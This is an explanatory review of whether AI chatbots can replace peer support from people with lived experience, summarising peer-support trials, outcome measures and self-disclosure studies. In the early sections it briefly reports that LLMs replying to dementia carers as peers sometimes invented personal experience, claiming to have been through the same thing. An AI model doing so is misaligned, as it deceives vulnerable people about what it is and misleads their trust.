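# Can emotional support from AI replace help from people with lived experience?

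## What lived-experience support is and what replacing it would mean

Lived-experience support is help that people in distress get from others who have been through the same thing, such as psychosis, addiction or the care of a parent with dementia. It ranges from a reply on an internet forum to a salaried job on a hospital ward. Roper, Sharpe and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Mental Health Lived Experience Workforce Describe and Enact*, trace the present salaried workforce to the 1960s, when people whom psychiatric services had detained and treated without consent began to organise for their rights. Britain's state mental health services rarely employed such workers before 2010, according to Lloyd-Evans, Mayo-Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials of peer support*. By 2014 some local services had more than 20 each, and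 27 US states let providers claim payment for peer support.

Many people now take the same distress to AI chatbots. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) attributes this partly to loneliness, a shortage of professionals and the low cost of the technology. It is hard to say whether a chatbot, which has no lived experience, can replace someone who has it, in part because people use "peer", "support" and "replace" loosely.

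Suppose a woman has just moved her mother, who has Alzheimer's disease, into a care home and feels she has abandoned her. Late that night she sends the same message to a forum for family carers and to a chatbot. The chatbot's reply arrives in seconds and is well written. It tells her that her feelings make sense, that many carers have them, and that she is doing her best. The first forum reply arrives at breakfast, from a man who moved his own mother into a care home two years ago. He writes that he felt guilty too, and that it took him months to see that needing help was not the same as failing.

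The woman is imaginary, but both replies resemble real ones. Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, collected posts from two online communities for people affected by dementia and had three large language models (LLMs) answer them in the style of a peer. LLMs are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and write their replies word by word. Some replies contained invented experience, a statement or hint that the machine had lived through something itself.

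The man at breakfast has two advantages over the chatbot. He is human, and he has done what she has just done. A kind neighbour who had never cared for anyone would have only the first.

### Who counts as a peer

Lived experience means having personally been through a condition or situation, but researchers define its scope differently. Roper and colleagues limit it to experience of mental ill health and of using, or failing to get, mental health services, and they leave family carers out of the workforce they describe. Goel and colleagues treat caring itself as lived experience. The broader usage fits the woman's case better because she wants to hear about caring.

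A peer support worker is a person, usually trained and paid, who uses their lived experience to support others in a similar situation. Roper and colleagues add that this experience must be part of the job title and an essential requirement of the post. Someone in such a post does not assess anyone, and reads clinical notes or attends clinical meetings only if the person using the service asks. Having been a patient is not enough to qualify. WHO's *One-to-one peer support by and for people with lived experience* (2019) describes effective peer supporters as skilled in deliberately using their experience to benefit someone else. Shared experience is also a matter of degree, and WHO asks for more in common than a diagnosis. The supporter and the person they support should share a view of what recovery means and of particular treatments, and many people also want a supporter of their own gender,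 faith, age or ethnic background.

Members of a mutual-help group share a problem and support one another. None of them is the designated helper, and someone who asks for help may be giving it a few months later. Alcoholics Anonymous is the best-known example, and the carers' forum works in much the same way.

Professional care comes from clinicians, therapists or case managers, whose authority rests on training. According to *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025), clinicians learn to assess risk and steer conversations towards treatment goals, while peer programmes encourage supporters to listen, share selectively from their own lives and hold back from telling people what to do. The distinction is less clear in practice, because peer programmes increasingly borrow techniques such as motivational interviewing, a counselling method for drawing out a person's own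 reasons to change.

A therapist who has had depression has lived experience but still gives professional care. *What Is the Value of Lived Experience Within Mental Health Professionals* (Davis and Clibbens, 2026) reviewed research on such professionals and excluded peer workers, because peer workers are expected to disclose and draw on their experience and do not deliver formal treatment. Therapists often don't disclose theirs, so a client may never learn that their therapist has had the same illness. *Leading by example* lists some of the reasons, including fear of stigma, worry about blurring the boundary with clients and, in countries such as Australia, rules that oblige health professionals to report "impaired" colleagues.

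Student volunteers, by contrast, are called peers but often have no lived experience of mental health difficulties. Pointon-Haas, Waqar and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic review of peer support interventions for student mental health*, gathered 28 papers on peer support in universities. Thirteen studies defined the helpers by seniority or year, eleven by course of study, and two by lived experience of mental health difficulties. The reviewers also use the phrase more broadly, writing of the "common lived experience of being a student". Some universities deliberately keep personal history out of the role. In the interviews for *Distressed or De-stressed?*, staff who supervise peer educators dismissed the idea that students might draw on their own mental health, and some thought it exploitative. Researchers have also tested peer support widely in schools, but the peers there need no lived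 experience, so *The effectiveness of peer support from a person with lived experience* sets those trials aside as uninformative about what such experience adds.

Helpers of this sort are peers by status, meaning they share the person's age or position but not necessarily the problem. The label depends on the problem as much as on the helper. A second-year student who has been homesick but never depressed has lived experience to offer a homesick first-year, but is only a peer by status to a depressed one.

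### What support consists of, and which chatbots offer it

Psychologists have long classified social support by what it does for the person who gets it. Cohen and Wills (1985), in *Stress, Social Support, and the Buffering Hypothesis*, describe four types. Esteem support lets people know that others value and accept them, faults included. Informational support helps them understand and cope with a problem. Companionship is time spent together, and instrumental support is money, goods or practical services. Cohen and Wills treat emotional support as another name for esteem support, but Cutrona and Suhr separate the two. In their scheme, as summarised in *Identifying Social Media‐Based Interactions That Help Adults to Adhere to Weight Loss*, emotional support includes empathetic listening and encouragement, while esteem support includes compliments, validation and relief from blame.

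The woman with the mother in care could use all of these. She wants someone to hear how bad she feels (emotional), to tell her that she is not a bad daughter (esteem), and to explain what to ask the home about staffing and medicines (informational). She may also be lonely in a suddenly quiet house. Cohen and Wills argued that support protects people from stress when it matches what the stress demands. They expected esteem and information to help with most troubles, and companionship or practical aid to help only when the trouble is a lack of those things. So a chatbot might serve her well on the night of the move but badly in the following weeks, if she is lonely. Neither the chatbot nor the forum can give practical help such as sitting with her mother on a Sunday.

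A support chatbot is any AI system that people use for emotional support, whether or not its makers intended that. Scripted chatbots choose from replies that people wrote in advance. Woebot, an app based on cognitive behavioural therapy, largely worked this way. LLM-based therapy apps generate a new reply each time and are instructed to behave somewhat like a counsellor. General assistants such as ChatGPT also generate their replies, and people use them for emotional support although they aren't specialised for it. The Jed Foundation's *When Young People Turn to AI for Emotional Support* describes companions as chatbots built "to act like a person" with whom the user can form a relationship.

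Regulators classify the same products by what their makers claim. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the maker of a chatbot meant to "diagnose, treat or cure" a disorder to provide evidence that it is safe and effective. An app for "stress" or "wellbeing" doesn't have to meet that requirement, even if it runs on identical software. For the question of lived experience, the technical difference between scripted chatbots and LLMs matters more. A scripted chatbot's replies include a made-up past only if a writer put one there. An LLM has learned from text in which people constantly talk about their lives, and it can produce "I've been there too" without anyone writing that line for it.

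### Three meanings of "substitute"

Someone who says that AI can, or cannot, substitute for peer support may mean any of these:

- Same outcomes: people who use AI end up as well, on some measure, as people who had the human help.
- Same jobs: the AI does the things that the human did, such as listening, explaining the care system or introducing someone to a group.
- Used instead: people turn to AI and go without human support that they would otherwise have had. This is displacement.

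Any one of these can easily happen without another. The woman's mood might recover as quickly with the chatbot as with the forum, so the outcome would be the same, but the chatbot would not have done the same job because it never put her in touch with another carer. She might also stop visiting the forum because the chatbot answers at two in the morning, even if the forum would have done her more good. Displacement might not be her choice, since a charity short of money could close the forum and put a chatbot on its website.

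Testing whether AI achieves the same outcomes as lived-experience support requires trials. Whether it does the same jobs can be judged only by looking closely at the conversations, and whether it displaces that support depends on what people would have done without AI, which is the hardest evidence to get. Public warnings tend not to specify which meaning they intend. The University of Minnesota's *APA Health Advisory Warns Against Generative AI Chatbots for Mental Health Care* reports that the American Psychological Association warned against using generic chatbots as a substitute for a qualified professional. That advice is about displacing professional care. Someone who can't reach a therapist or a peer isn't giving up help from either by writing to a chatbot.

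### Separating the human from the shared experience

Let A stand for the benefit a person gets from a human who shares the experience, B for the benefit from a human who does not, and C for the benefit from an AI. Then A minus B is the worth of shared experience, B minus C is the worth of a human, and the whole gap between peer and chatbot is the sum of the two:

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

Suppose people improve by 6 points on some scale with a peer, 6 with a friendly stranger who has the same training, and 4 with a chatbot. The 2-point gap between peer and chatbot then comes entirely from the peer being human. If people improved by only 4 points with the stranger, the gap would come entirely from the peer's shared experience. A study comparing only peers and chatbots would find the same gap in both cases, but a helpline could recruit any kind, trained volunteer in the first case and would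 need people with lived experience in the second.

The split has some theoretical support. *Mechanisms Linking Social Ties and Support to Physical and Mental Health* (2011) proposes that "significant others", such as family, specialise in love and practical help, while "experientially similar others", who have faced the same thing, specialise in empathy, help with coping and an example to follow. If that is right, A minus B will be large for some kinds of support and close to zero for others. Either difference could also be negative. Goel and colleagues point out that carers may value AI because it does not judge them, expects nothing in return and does not depend on somebody else being free. A chatbot might therefore be better than a neighbour for confessing something shameful.

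Comparing peer supporters with other supporters isolates the effect of lived experience only if the two groups are alike in every other way, and real studies seldom manage this. Lloyd-Evans and colleagues sorted trials of peer support into mutual support groups, peer support added to ordinary care, and services in which peers hold posts that clinicians would normally hold. Trials that add a peer to ordinary care measure the combined effect of extra human attention and shared experience. Trials that put a peer in a clinician's post come much closer to isolating the effect of experience, but clinicians have longer professional training, so a difference in results could reflect training instead.

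Some mental health professionals have lived experience that they don't disclose. *The Social Drama of Mental Health Professionals* cites surveys in which 53% of mental health professionals in a British project reported lived experience, 75% of 101 in the United States reported a history of mental illness, and more than 84% of 215 in Germany reported a mental health crisis. The true shares are uncertain, because people with a history may have been more likely to respond and the surveys asked about different things. Even if the true shares were half as large, a trial comparing peers with professionals would still partly compare people who talk about their experience with people who keep it to themselves.

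### How trials measure the difference

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign people to different kinds of help at random. Carers who choose a forum may be more sociable, or less desperate, than those who choose a chatbot. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, including those that nobody measured, so a later gap between the groups comes from the help or from luck.

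The meaning of a trial's result depends on what the comparison group receives. In a waiting-list trial, that group receives the treatment only after the study ends. Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list therefore gives a value for C but not for A or B. The design may also make the treatment look more effective than it is, because people who expect help soon may put off looking for it elsewhere. Other trials compare the new help with usual care (whatever local services ordinarily provide) or with another active treatment.

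Trials use different scales, so reviewers convert the results into a standardised mean difference (SMD). This is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If the groups end 2 points apart and the standard deviation is 5 points, the SMD is 0.4. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The sign depends on the scale and the order of subtraction, so a negative SMD for depression often means the treatment helped.

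Showing that AI is as good as a human requires a non-inferiority trial, in which researchers set in advance the largest shortfall they would accept. If the margin is 2 points on a depression scale, one trial might find the chatbot group 0.5 points worse, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) from 1.5 points better to 2.5 points worse. The difference is not statistically significant, but the trial has not shown non-inferiority because the true shortfall could exceed 2 points. A larger trial that finds the same 0.5-point difference, with an interval from 0.5 points better to 1.5 points worse, does show non-inferiority. "No significant difference" is a much weaker finding, and a small enough trial will produce it for almost any pair of treatments.

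Two questionnaires appear repeatedly. The GAD-7 has seven questions about anxiety, and the PHQ-9 has nine about depression. People rate how often each problem has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", so totals range from 0 to 21 on the GAD-7 and from 0 to 27 on the PHQ-9. On both, 10 is the usual threshold for at least moderate symptoms. The last PHQ-9 question is about thoughts of death or self-harm, so a high answer to it needs attention whatever the total.

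Advocates of peer support often aim for personal recovery, which means regaining hope, control and a meaningful life whether or not the symptoms go away. Lloyd-Evans and colleagues therefore looked for measures of hope, empowerment and self-rated recovery as well as symptoms. A man who still hears voices but has gone back to work and sees his friends again may have gained a great deal from his peer support worker, even if his PHQ-9 score has hardly changed.

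## Trials of peer support workers against professionals and usual care

Nobody seems to have run a sizeable trial comparing peers with equally trained supporters who lack their experience. Such a trial would directly measure A minus B, the value of shared experience. The closest trials are a handful in which mental health services hired peers and professionals for the same job. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, searched for these up to March 2012. Its review, *Involving adults who use mental health services as providers*, covers five of them, with 581 people.

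### Peers and professionals in the same job

In four of the five trials, the workers were case managers, who coordinate a person's care and help with practical matters. In the fifth, they led group therapy. Clients of the peers and of the professionals did not differ significantly in quality of life, symptoms, satisfaction, hospital admissions or length of stay, and similar numbers left the trials early.

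The peers' clients used crisis and emergency services slightly less (SMD -0.34, 95% CI -0.60 to -0.07), but the reviewers rated the evidence for this as low quality. According to *The effectiveness of one-to-one peer support in mental health services* (White, Foster and colleagues, 2020), the reviewers suspected that some clients had misremembered their visits and that some trial teams had reported this outcome selectively.

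The peers also spent more time with clients in person than the professionals did, and less time in the office, on the telephone, or with clients' friends and relatives. So even where both had the same job title, the trials compared how they worked as well as their backgrounds.

Lloyd-Evans and colleagues reviewed trials only in people with severe mental illness and found three of this type, with 411 people but very little usable data. In one, with 114 people in the analysis, the peers' clients may have had fewer hospital admissions (risk ratio 0.68, 95% CI 0.45 to 1.03). In another, with 87 people, the SMD for satisfaction was 0.48 (CI 0.05 to 0.91). Negative figures favour peers elsewhere in the review, so this result appears to mean that clients were less satisfied with the peers. The reviewers had very low confidence in both results.

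### What "no significant difference" leaves open

Cochrane's standardized mean difference for general symptoms is -0.24 (95% confidence interval -0.52 to 0.05). The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant, but this does not show that peers and professionals do equally well.

If 0.2 is the largest difference anyone would ignore, the whole interval would have to lie between -0.2 and 0.2 to show that peers and professionals are equivalent. It extends to -0.52, a medium-sized difference, so the trials don't show equivalence. They are compatible with no difference and with one that most clinicians would care about.

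Cochrane's reviewers do not specify in their summary whether a negative difference favours peers or professionals. By the usual convention, a negative figure for symptoms means that the peers' clients had milder ones. In that case, peers could be better by half a standard deviation or worse by at most 0.05, which is well inside the margin of 0.2, so they pass a test of non-inferiority. If a negative figure favours professionals instead, peers could be worse by 0.52, more than twice the margin, and they fail the test.

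There is some reason to worry about the second possibility. White and colleagues, who say what their signs mean, had symptom scores from only one trial in which peers replaced other staff. Among its 96 participants, symptoms were worse with peers by 0.35 (95% CI -0.05 to 0.75), which isn't significant either. The Cochrane figure doesn't establish equivalence, whichever group it favours, and A minus B for symptoms could be a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

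Much larger trials would settle this. If peers and professionals were equally effective, a trial would need roughly 1,050 people to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a margin of 0.2, almost twice as many as all five Cochrane trials had combined. The interval for symptoms is about as wide as a comparison of only 190 people would produce.

### Adding a peer to usual care

Most trials add a peer support worker to usual care, so they can't separate the effect of shared experience from that of extra human attention. Their results are still useful because a service considering peers usually has to decide whether to add them to its existing care.

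Cochrane pooled six such trials with 2,215 people and found no significant differences in quality of life, empowerment, social relations, satisfaction, attendance or hospital use. None of the six measured symptoms. Some of the confidence intervals are so wide that we can learn almost nothing from the comparison. For satisfaction, for example, the SMD is 0.76, with an interval from -0.59 to 2.10.

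Later reviews included more trials. White and colleagues reviewed 19 trials of one-to-one support with 3,329 people, 15 of which added a peer to other care. *The effectiveness of peer support for individuals with mental illness* (Smit, Miguel and colleagues, 2022) pooled 28 trials of individual and group support with 4,152 people. The table compares the results of both reviews with those of Lloyd-Evans and colleagues for peer support added to standard care. Signs are set so that a positive SMD always favours peer support, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

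| Outcome | Lloyd-Evans and colleagues | White and colleagues | Smit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal recovery | 0.24 (0.09 to 0.39) | 0.22 (0.01 to 0.42) | 0.15 (0.04 to 0.27) |
| Hope | 0.14 (0.02 to 0.27) | not pooled | part of personal recovery |
| Empowerment | 2.67 (-2.02 to 7.35) | 0.23 (0.04 to 0.42) | part of personal recovery |
| Symptoms | 0.07 (-0.24 to 0.39) | 0.01 (-0.20 to 0.21) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
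| Quality of life | -0.04 (-0.24 to 0.16) | 0.08 (-0.11 to 0.26) | 0.08 (-0.02 to 0.18), with social functioning |

All three reviews found that peer support slightly improved personal recovery. An SMD of 0.2 means that the average person with a peer supporter scores higher than about 58% of people without one, compared with 50% if peer support had no effect. Quality of life barely changed. The first empowerment figure is unreliable because it comes from two trials with very different results.

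Smit and colleagues found a small benefit for symptoms, while the other two teams found almost none. The timing of the measurements probably explains some of this difference. Smit and colleagues used scores from the end of the programme, whereas White and colleagues used each trial's longest follow-up, typically about a year. In Smit and colleagues' later measurements, the benefit was still there at six to nine months (0.17) but had shrunk to 0.10 by 12 to 18 months, with an interval from -0.21 to 0.40. Nine of their 30 trials also used a waiting list as the comparison, which can make a treatment look more effective than it is.

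Peer support may ease symptoms for some months, but there is little evidence that the relief lasts. In the trials of people with depression, the pooled result was too uncertain to show whether peer support helped (0.19, 95% CI -0.20 to 0.58). Five of those seven trials were about depression around childbirth, so they provide little evidence about depression in general.

The quality of the trials is a larger problem than any of these differences. Smit and colleagues judged 21 of their 30 trials to be at high risk of bias and only three at low risk. White and colleagues found that many trial teams had measured outcomes and then not reported them fully. *Peer support for people with schizophrenia or other serious mental illness*, a 2019 Cochrane review by Chien, Clifton and colleagues, found no effect on hope and none on personal recovery at one to six months, although only three trials had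 data on recovery. Researchers who graded 35 reviews of peer support rated this one as high quality and the other 34 as low or critically low. A small gain in personal recovery is the most consistent finding in this literature, but it is still uncertain.

### After hospital and crisis care

Three trials, each with several hundred people, show how much depends on who gets the support and what it consists of.

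White and colleagues include a 2018 trial in England by Johnson and colleagues, which enrolled 441 adults under the care of crisis teams, which treat people at home during a psychiatric emergency. Half of them got a peer support worker to help them through a self-management programme, and the other half got the programme's workbook without the worker. Giving both groups the workbook was a good choice, because any difference between them then comes from the worker and not from the written material. The trial can't show whether the worker needed to have been through a crisis.

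Gillard, Bremner and colleagues (2022), in *Peer support for discharge from inpatient mental health care*, tested a looser kind of support on people who were more unwell. Their trial, ENRICH, recruited 590 patients from psychiatric wards in seven English mental health services, all of whom had had at least one other admission in the previous two years. Half got ordinary follow-up care, and half got a peer worker as well. The peer worker was meant to visit on the ward, then meet the patient weekly for ten weeks after discharge and fortnightly for six more weeks. The workers had about eight weeks of training, and their main task was to help patients find support in the community rather than provide it themselves.

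Within a year, 47% of the peer group and 50% of the comparison group had been readmitted (adjusted risk ratio 0.97, confidence interval 0.82 to 1.14). The groups also did not differ significantly in symptoms, hope, social contacts or days in hospital. Gillard and colleagues concluded that services should not pay for peer support expecting it to keep such patients out of hospital.

That advice follows from the result, but it doesn't imply that peer support is ineffective. The confidence interval for the difference in readmissions runs from 11 percentage points in favour of peer support to 5 points against it, so a useful reduction is still possible. The team interviewed only 52% of the patients at four months, so the evidence on hope and quality of life is limited. The peer group scored 0.17 points higher on a seven-point quality-of-life scale (95% CI -0.01 to 0.36), about 0.15 of a standard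 deviation, which is the same size as the small effects in the reviews. The team did not measure empowerment or self-rated recovery, the two outcomes on which earlier trials had found a benefit.

The result for Black patients deserves a follow-up. Their odds of readmission were much lower with a peer worker (odds ratio 0.40, 95% CI 0.17 to 0.94), while the odds ratio for everyone else was 1.12. Gillard and colleagues planned this comparison in advance, which makes it more credible than a pattern noticed afterwards, but it rests on 94 people and was one of several subgroup comparisons.

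UPSIDES is the largest individual trial to reach a more favourable result. It recruited 615 people with severe mental illness at six sites in Germany, Uganda, Tanzania, Israel and India. The trial team offered half up to six months of peer support at once and put the other half on a waiting list. Support was one to one at most sites and in small groups in Israel. The main outcome was social inclusion, measured with a 16-item questionnaire eight months after the start.

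The difference in total score on that questionnaire narrowly missed statistical significance in an intention-to-treat analysis, which includes everyone in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they turned up. Two of the questionnaire's three parts improved, as people with peer support felt less isolated and more accepted. The third part, about going out and doing things with others, didn't change, though much of the trial took place during COVID-19 restrictions. Hope and empowerment also improved, but stage of recovery and day-to-day functioning did not.

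When the team left out the 50 people in the peer group who had fewer than three sessions, the difference in total score also became significant. That analysis is weaker evidence, since people who keep coming may differ from those who stop. By the usual standards, the trial did not meet its main target, and its gains on other measures are promising but unproven.

ENRICH and UPSIDES appear to contradict each other, but they tested different kinds of support in different groups of patients. The patients in ENRICH had just left a psychiatric ward, and about half had been there involuntarily. UPSIDES recruited more widely, through clinics, patient groups and advertising. Building a relationship and sharing experience were central to the support in UPSIDES and less prominent in ENRICH. The comparison groups also differed, which matters because people on a waiting list know that they are missing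 out. Nobody can tell which of these differences led to the different results. Goldfarb, Grayzman and colleagues (2026) later asked people who had used the support in UPSIDES what it was like, in *Experiences of service users receiving peer support in mental health services*. Their answers may help explain the results but cannot replace a direct comparison.

### Peer support online

Online peer support is the closest human equivalent to a chatbot, because the person in distress types or reads on a screen and often never meets the peer. There are few trials of it, and they are hard to interpret.

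Lloyd-Evans and colleagues included a trial of 300 people in which the support was an unmoderated internet group. A year later, group members were better off by 0.42 on depression and anxiety and by 1.42 on quality of life. The quality of life effect is many times larger than any of the pooled results above, and the reviewers had very low confidence in it. It is more likely to reflect a fault in the data or the design than a real benefit of the group. There was almost no difference in personal recovery (0.11, 95% CI -0.13 to 0.35).

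Two other trials are more useful here because they tested what a peer adds to a computer programme. In Australia, Proudfoot and colleagues assigned 407 people with bipolar disorder to an online education programme, the same programme with online coaching from a peer, or a comparison condition that gave them attention but no treatment. Simon and colleagues gave 118 people with bipolar disorder an online tool for planning their recovery, with or without an online peer coach. Their trial lasted three weeks and measured how much people used the tool, not whether they felt better. Neither trial included a coach who had never been ill, so neither can show whether any benefit came from the coach's lived experience or from having a human coach at all.

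The *Protocol for the MyPREPED trial*, from July 2026, describes an Australian study in which peer workers will deliver a digital self-management tool to young people. The study has no results yet. It is partly a response to rapid growth in the peer workforce. The number of paid peer workers in Australia's specialised mental health facilities rose by an average of 18% a year between 2017–18 and 2021–22.

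### Does shared experience add nothing?

A sceptic could argue that shared experience adds nothing, because clients do about equally well when peers and professionals do the same job. If shared experience had any value of its own, the peers' clients would do better. On this view, a kind, competent person without it (or perhaps a machine) would do as well as a peer.

The trials haven't shown that clients of peer workers and professionals did equally well, because the confidence intervals are too wide. Even if a large trial did show this, it wouldn't follow that shared experience has no benefit, because professionals have training that peers lack. A trial that puts peers in professionals' jobs measures the benefit of shared experience minus the benefit of professional training. A result of zero means that the two benefits are the same size, so shared experience would be worth nothing only if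 training were too.

Whether shared experience explains these results depends on how much a case manager's training contributes. If it contributes a lot, then peers who match case managers after a short course must be contributing something else, and shared experience is the obvious candidate. If most of the benefit comes from having someone who reliably turns up and helps with the paperwork, then training and shared experience both add little. The trials of peers don't settle which is true.

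The sceptic is also relying on the wrong measurements. White and colleagues point out that none of the trials in which peers stood in for other staff contributed data on personal recovery or empowerment, the areas where peer support appears to help. *The Effectiveness of Peer Support in Personal and Clinical Recovery* treats personal recovery as the main outcome for this reason, with symptoms second.

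Choosing a different outcome doesn't solve every problem, however, because even "empowerment" covers several things. Among the trials that White and colleagues pooled, some teams measured whether people could manage their own health care, some measured general confidence in dealing with problems, and some used a scale that depends heavily on hope. A service can't tell from a small average gain across these measures which improvement to expect.

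**Unblinded ratings.** People in these trials know whether they have a peer supporter, and most of the favourable outcomes are their own ratings of how they feel. Someone who has met a friendly worker every week for months may give more hopeful answers partly out of gratitude, and someone on a waiting list may give gloomier ones out of disappointment. In UPSIDES, all the improvements were in participants' answers about themselves, while researchers' ratings of their functioning did not improve.

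This bias would make peer support look better than it is, but two things weaken the objection. Recovery and hope are feelings about one's own life, so they can only be measured by asking people. And in Smit and colleagues' analysis, the three trials at low risk of bias showed a larger effect on symptoms (0.52) than the rest, the opposite of what one would expect if bias were producing the benefit. Three trials are too few to put much weight on, but they don't support the claim that the effect disappears in careful trials.

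In several of the older trials, the peers did a clinician's job, so their lived experience may hardly have come up. White and colleagues found that social support was 0.30 lower among people whose peer worker had replaced another member of staff, though this result comes from one trial and its confidence interval includes zero. Social support was 0.23 higher where the peer was an additional worker. White and colleagues suggest that a case manager's post leaves peers little room to work in their own way. Only five of the 19 trials they reviewed explained the theory or process behind the peer support.

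The meaning of "peer" also varies. *Peer-Led Models Focussed on Emotional Distress and Suicide Prevention*, a review from February 2026, includes a programme for depressed parents in which the peer worker's relevant experience was of the child welfare system. The result of a trial like that might show little about the value of having been depressed. For some conditions there is barely any evidence. *Implementation and Outcomes of Peer Support Workers in Services* (Begum‐Meades, Guillemard and colleagues, 2026), which searched for studies of peer workers in personality disorder services up to August 2025, starts by noting that little is known about them. About a fifth of the ENRICH patients had a personality disorder diagnosis, and peer support did no more for them than for the others.

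Peer workers can't do much good if people rarely meet them. Patients in the ENRICH trial were meant to have 14 meetings with their peer worker, but on average they had 1.8 on the ward and 4.4 after discharge. Some left hospital at short notice before they had got to know their worker, and none could choose their worker. In another trial, which assigned whole services to have peer workers or not, only 57% of people in the services with peer workers used them.

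Gillard and colleagues estimated the effect of peer support on patients who would take up the offer, meaning at least two meetings with at least one after discharge. They compared these patients with those in the other group who would probably have done the same. This is fairer than comparing patients who came with those who didn't, who may have been more unwell to begin with. The risk of readmission was 12% lower with peer support (risk ratio 0.88, 95% CI 0.76 to 0.99). The upper end of the interval is close to 1, and the estimate depends on assumptions about who would have come. Gillard and colleagues call the effect small and say it does not change their overall result.

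Low uptake makes the effect of peer support harder to measure, but it is also a finding about peer support if patients didn't think the peer workers were worth meeting. A person offered a peer worker may decline because the match feels wrong, they are too ill, or they want to leave the hospital world behind. Peer workers might have done more good with more meetings, but a service can't count on better attendance than a well-organised trial achieved.

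Because of these four problems, the trials can't show that shared experience is worthless. But the problems aren't evidence that it has value, and advocates of peer support could too easily keep using them to explain away every disappointing result. Advocates should be willing to say what would count against shared experience. The obvious test is a trial in which peers and non-peers get the same training, offer the same open-ended support to similar people, and are judged on personal recovery as well as symptoms. If the difference between peers and non-peers were near zero, with a narrow confidence interval, the case for shared experience as an active ingredient would be weak.

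The closest anyone has come to comparing peers with non-peers in the same role is a 2015 Canadian pilot study by Wrobleski and colleagues. All 21 participants saw an occupational therapist. One group also got help managing their own condition from a peer worker, and the other got this help from a mental health worker who was not a peer. White and colleagues could not use any of the study's results.

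## How shared experience is thought to help

Where there are no trials, interviews and small experiments give some idea of what shared experience might add. Researchers have proposed several ways it could help. Some may work only if the supporter has been through the same thing. Others may work with anyone who makes the effort, or through words alone, in which case a leaflet or a chatbot could help just as much.

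Hackmann, Green and colleagues (*Mental health peer support relationship*, 2025) reviewed 20 studies of one-to-one, face-to-face peer support, nearly all based on interviews. They looked for chains in which a feature of the relationship changes what a person believes, and the new belief changes how well the person does. For example, a peer worker talks about recovering, and the listener comes to believe that people like them can get better and becomes more hopeful. The chains are plausible, but the team inferred some of the beliefs themselves, partly from attachment theory, which traces adult relationships back to early bonds with caregivers. They did not look at harms.

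Interviews also can't show how someone would have done with a different helper. In *The 'Paths to everyday life' (PEER) trial*, members of Danish peer-led groups generally found the groups helpful, but some couldn't say how. Goldfarb and colleagues interviewed 33 UPSIDES participants, chosen from those who had benefited most and least, and found that both described much the same experiences. So people's memories of what helped may be a poor guide to what made them better.

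### Credibility

The simplest argument for peer supporters is that they understand a problem because they have had it. When a peer worker mentions having had the same trouble, the listener infers that this person understands and won't be shocked, and so tells them more and takes their advice more seriously. Hackmann and colleagues quote someone in an Australian recovery programme who said of peer workers, "I know I can open up more without being embarrassed". The women in *A home for body and soul*, who were recovering from addiction, all thought it essential to have a counsellor or peer who had recovered from it, and had little patience with "textbook" helpers.

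Experiments on credibility mostly use therapists, because researchers can change what a therapist reveals while keeping everything else the same. *The impact of counselor self-disclosure on clients* (Henretty, Currier and colleagues, 2014) pooled 53 studies comparing counsellors who revealed something about themselves with counsellors who didn't. People thought better of the counsellors who did, and expected to tell them more. Disclosures that revealed a similarity had especially positive effects, and also made people more willing to come back. However, the results varied with the researchers' bias for or against disclosure, and with whether the study used a real session or a written transcript.

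The experiments in *Leading by example* were a stricter test. In the first, 282 therapists and therapy clients read about the opening session of group therapy for depression. In three of the four versions, the therapist claimed to understand how hard it is to live with depression, and only the reason differed: the therapist had treated it for years, had recovered from it, or still had it. In the fourth, the therapist made no such claim. Participants rated all four therapists about equally on likeability, expertise and how much the therapy would help.

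That is evidence against a strong effect on credibility, at least for therapists. But therapists already have the authority of their profession, while peer workers may have little besides shared experience to give people a reason to trust them. The participants in these experiments also didn't have to confide in the therapist. *How therapist self-disclosure relates to alliance and outcomes* (Levitt, Minami and colleagues, 2016) studied 52 real pairs of therapists and clients at a university counselling centre. Clients had fewer symptoms after sessions in which the therapist's disclosures conveyed similarity. But this is only a correlation, and therapists may find it easier to say "me too" to clients who are already doing better.

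In addiction treatment, counsellors with and without a history of addiction do the same job, so their results can be compared. People in recovery founded many of the early treatment centres, and largely believed that they were the best people to help others recover, or the only ones who could. Research has since found counsellors without such a history equally effective, according to *Substance Abuse Counselors' Recovery Status and Self-Schemas* (Nielson, 2016). This comparison comes closer to isolating the value of shared experience (A minus B) than the trials of peers and case managers do, since both groups work as trained counsellors. But a history of addiction can't be randomly assigned, so the two groups may differ in other ways, and "equally effective" may again mean only that no study found a significant difference.

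Nielson interviewed 12 counsellors, half of them in recovery. Those in recovery tended to see people with addictions as permanently different from everyone else ("Once a pickle, never a cucumber") and to count themselves in the same group as their patients. The others saw addiction as one form of a struggle that everybody has. Both groups felt able to relate to their patients, but for opposite reasons.

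Some people trust peers less because of the peers' history. Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness, implementation, and experiences of peer support approaches for mental health*, reviewed 35 earlier reviews and found that some service users doubted peer workers' knowledge because they lacked formal training. Only people with shared experience can have the credibility that comes from it, but it is unclear how much that credibility improves recovery.

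### Hope from someone who recovered

A person who has been ill for years may never have met anyone who got better. If they meet a peer worker who has the same diagnosis and a job, they may conclude that they could do the same and start trying. In the studies that Hackmann and colleagues reviewed, hope was the outcome people most often linked to sharing experience. One of the UPSIDES interviewees, a 28-year-old man in Uganda, told Goldfarb and colleagues that he gained hope when he learned that his peer worker was also a service user, and that he then found the courage to look for work.

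The experiments on therapists support part of this. Participants rated how well a therapist represented what the group hoped to become, on a scale from 1 to 7. A therapist who had recovered from depression averaged 5.4, while one who still had it and one who disclosed nothing each averaged 4.4. In the second experiment, with 263 people, a therapist who had recovered from depression scored 5.6 with a depression group, and one who had recovered from anxiety scored 5.0. So the example seems to work best when the person has recovered from the same condition.

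However, participants did not expect significantly more from therapy with the recovered therapist. That rating is the closest these experiments came to measuring hope. The recovered therapist scored slightly higher on it both times, by a little over 0.2 of a standard deviation, but the experiments were too small to reliably detect a difference of that size. Trials of peer support have found a gain in personal recovery of about the same size.

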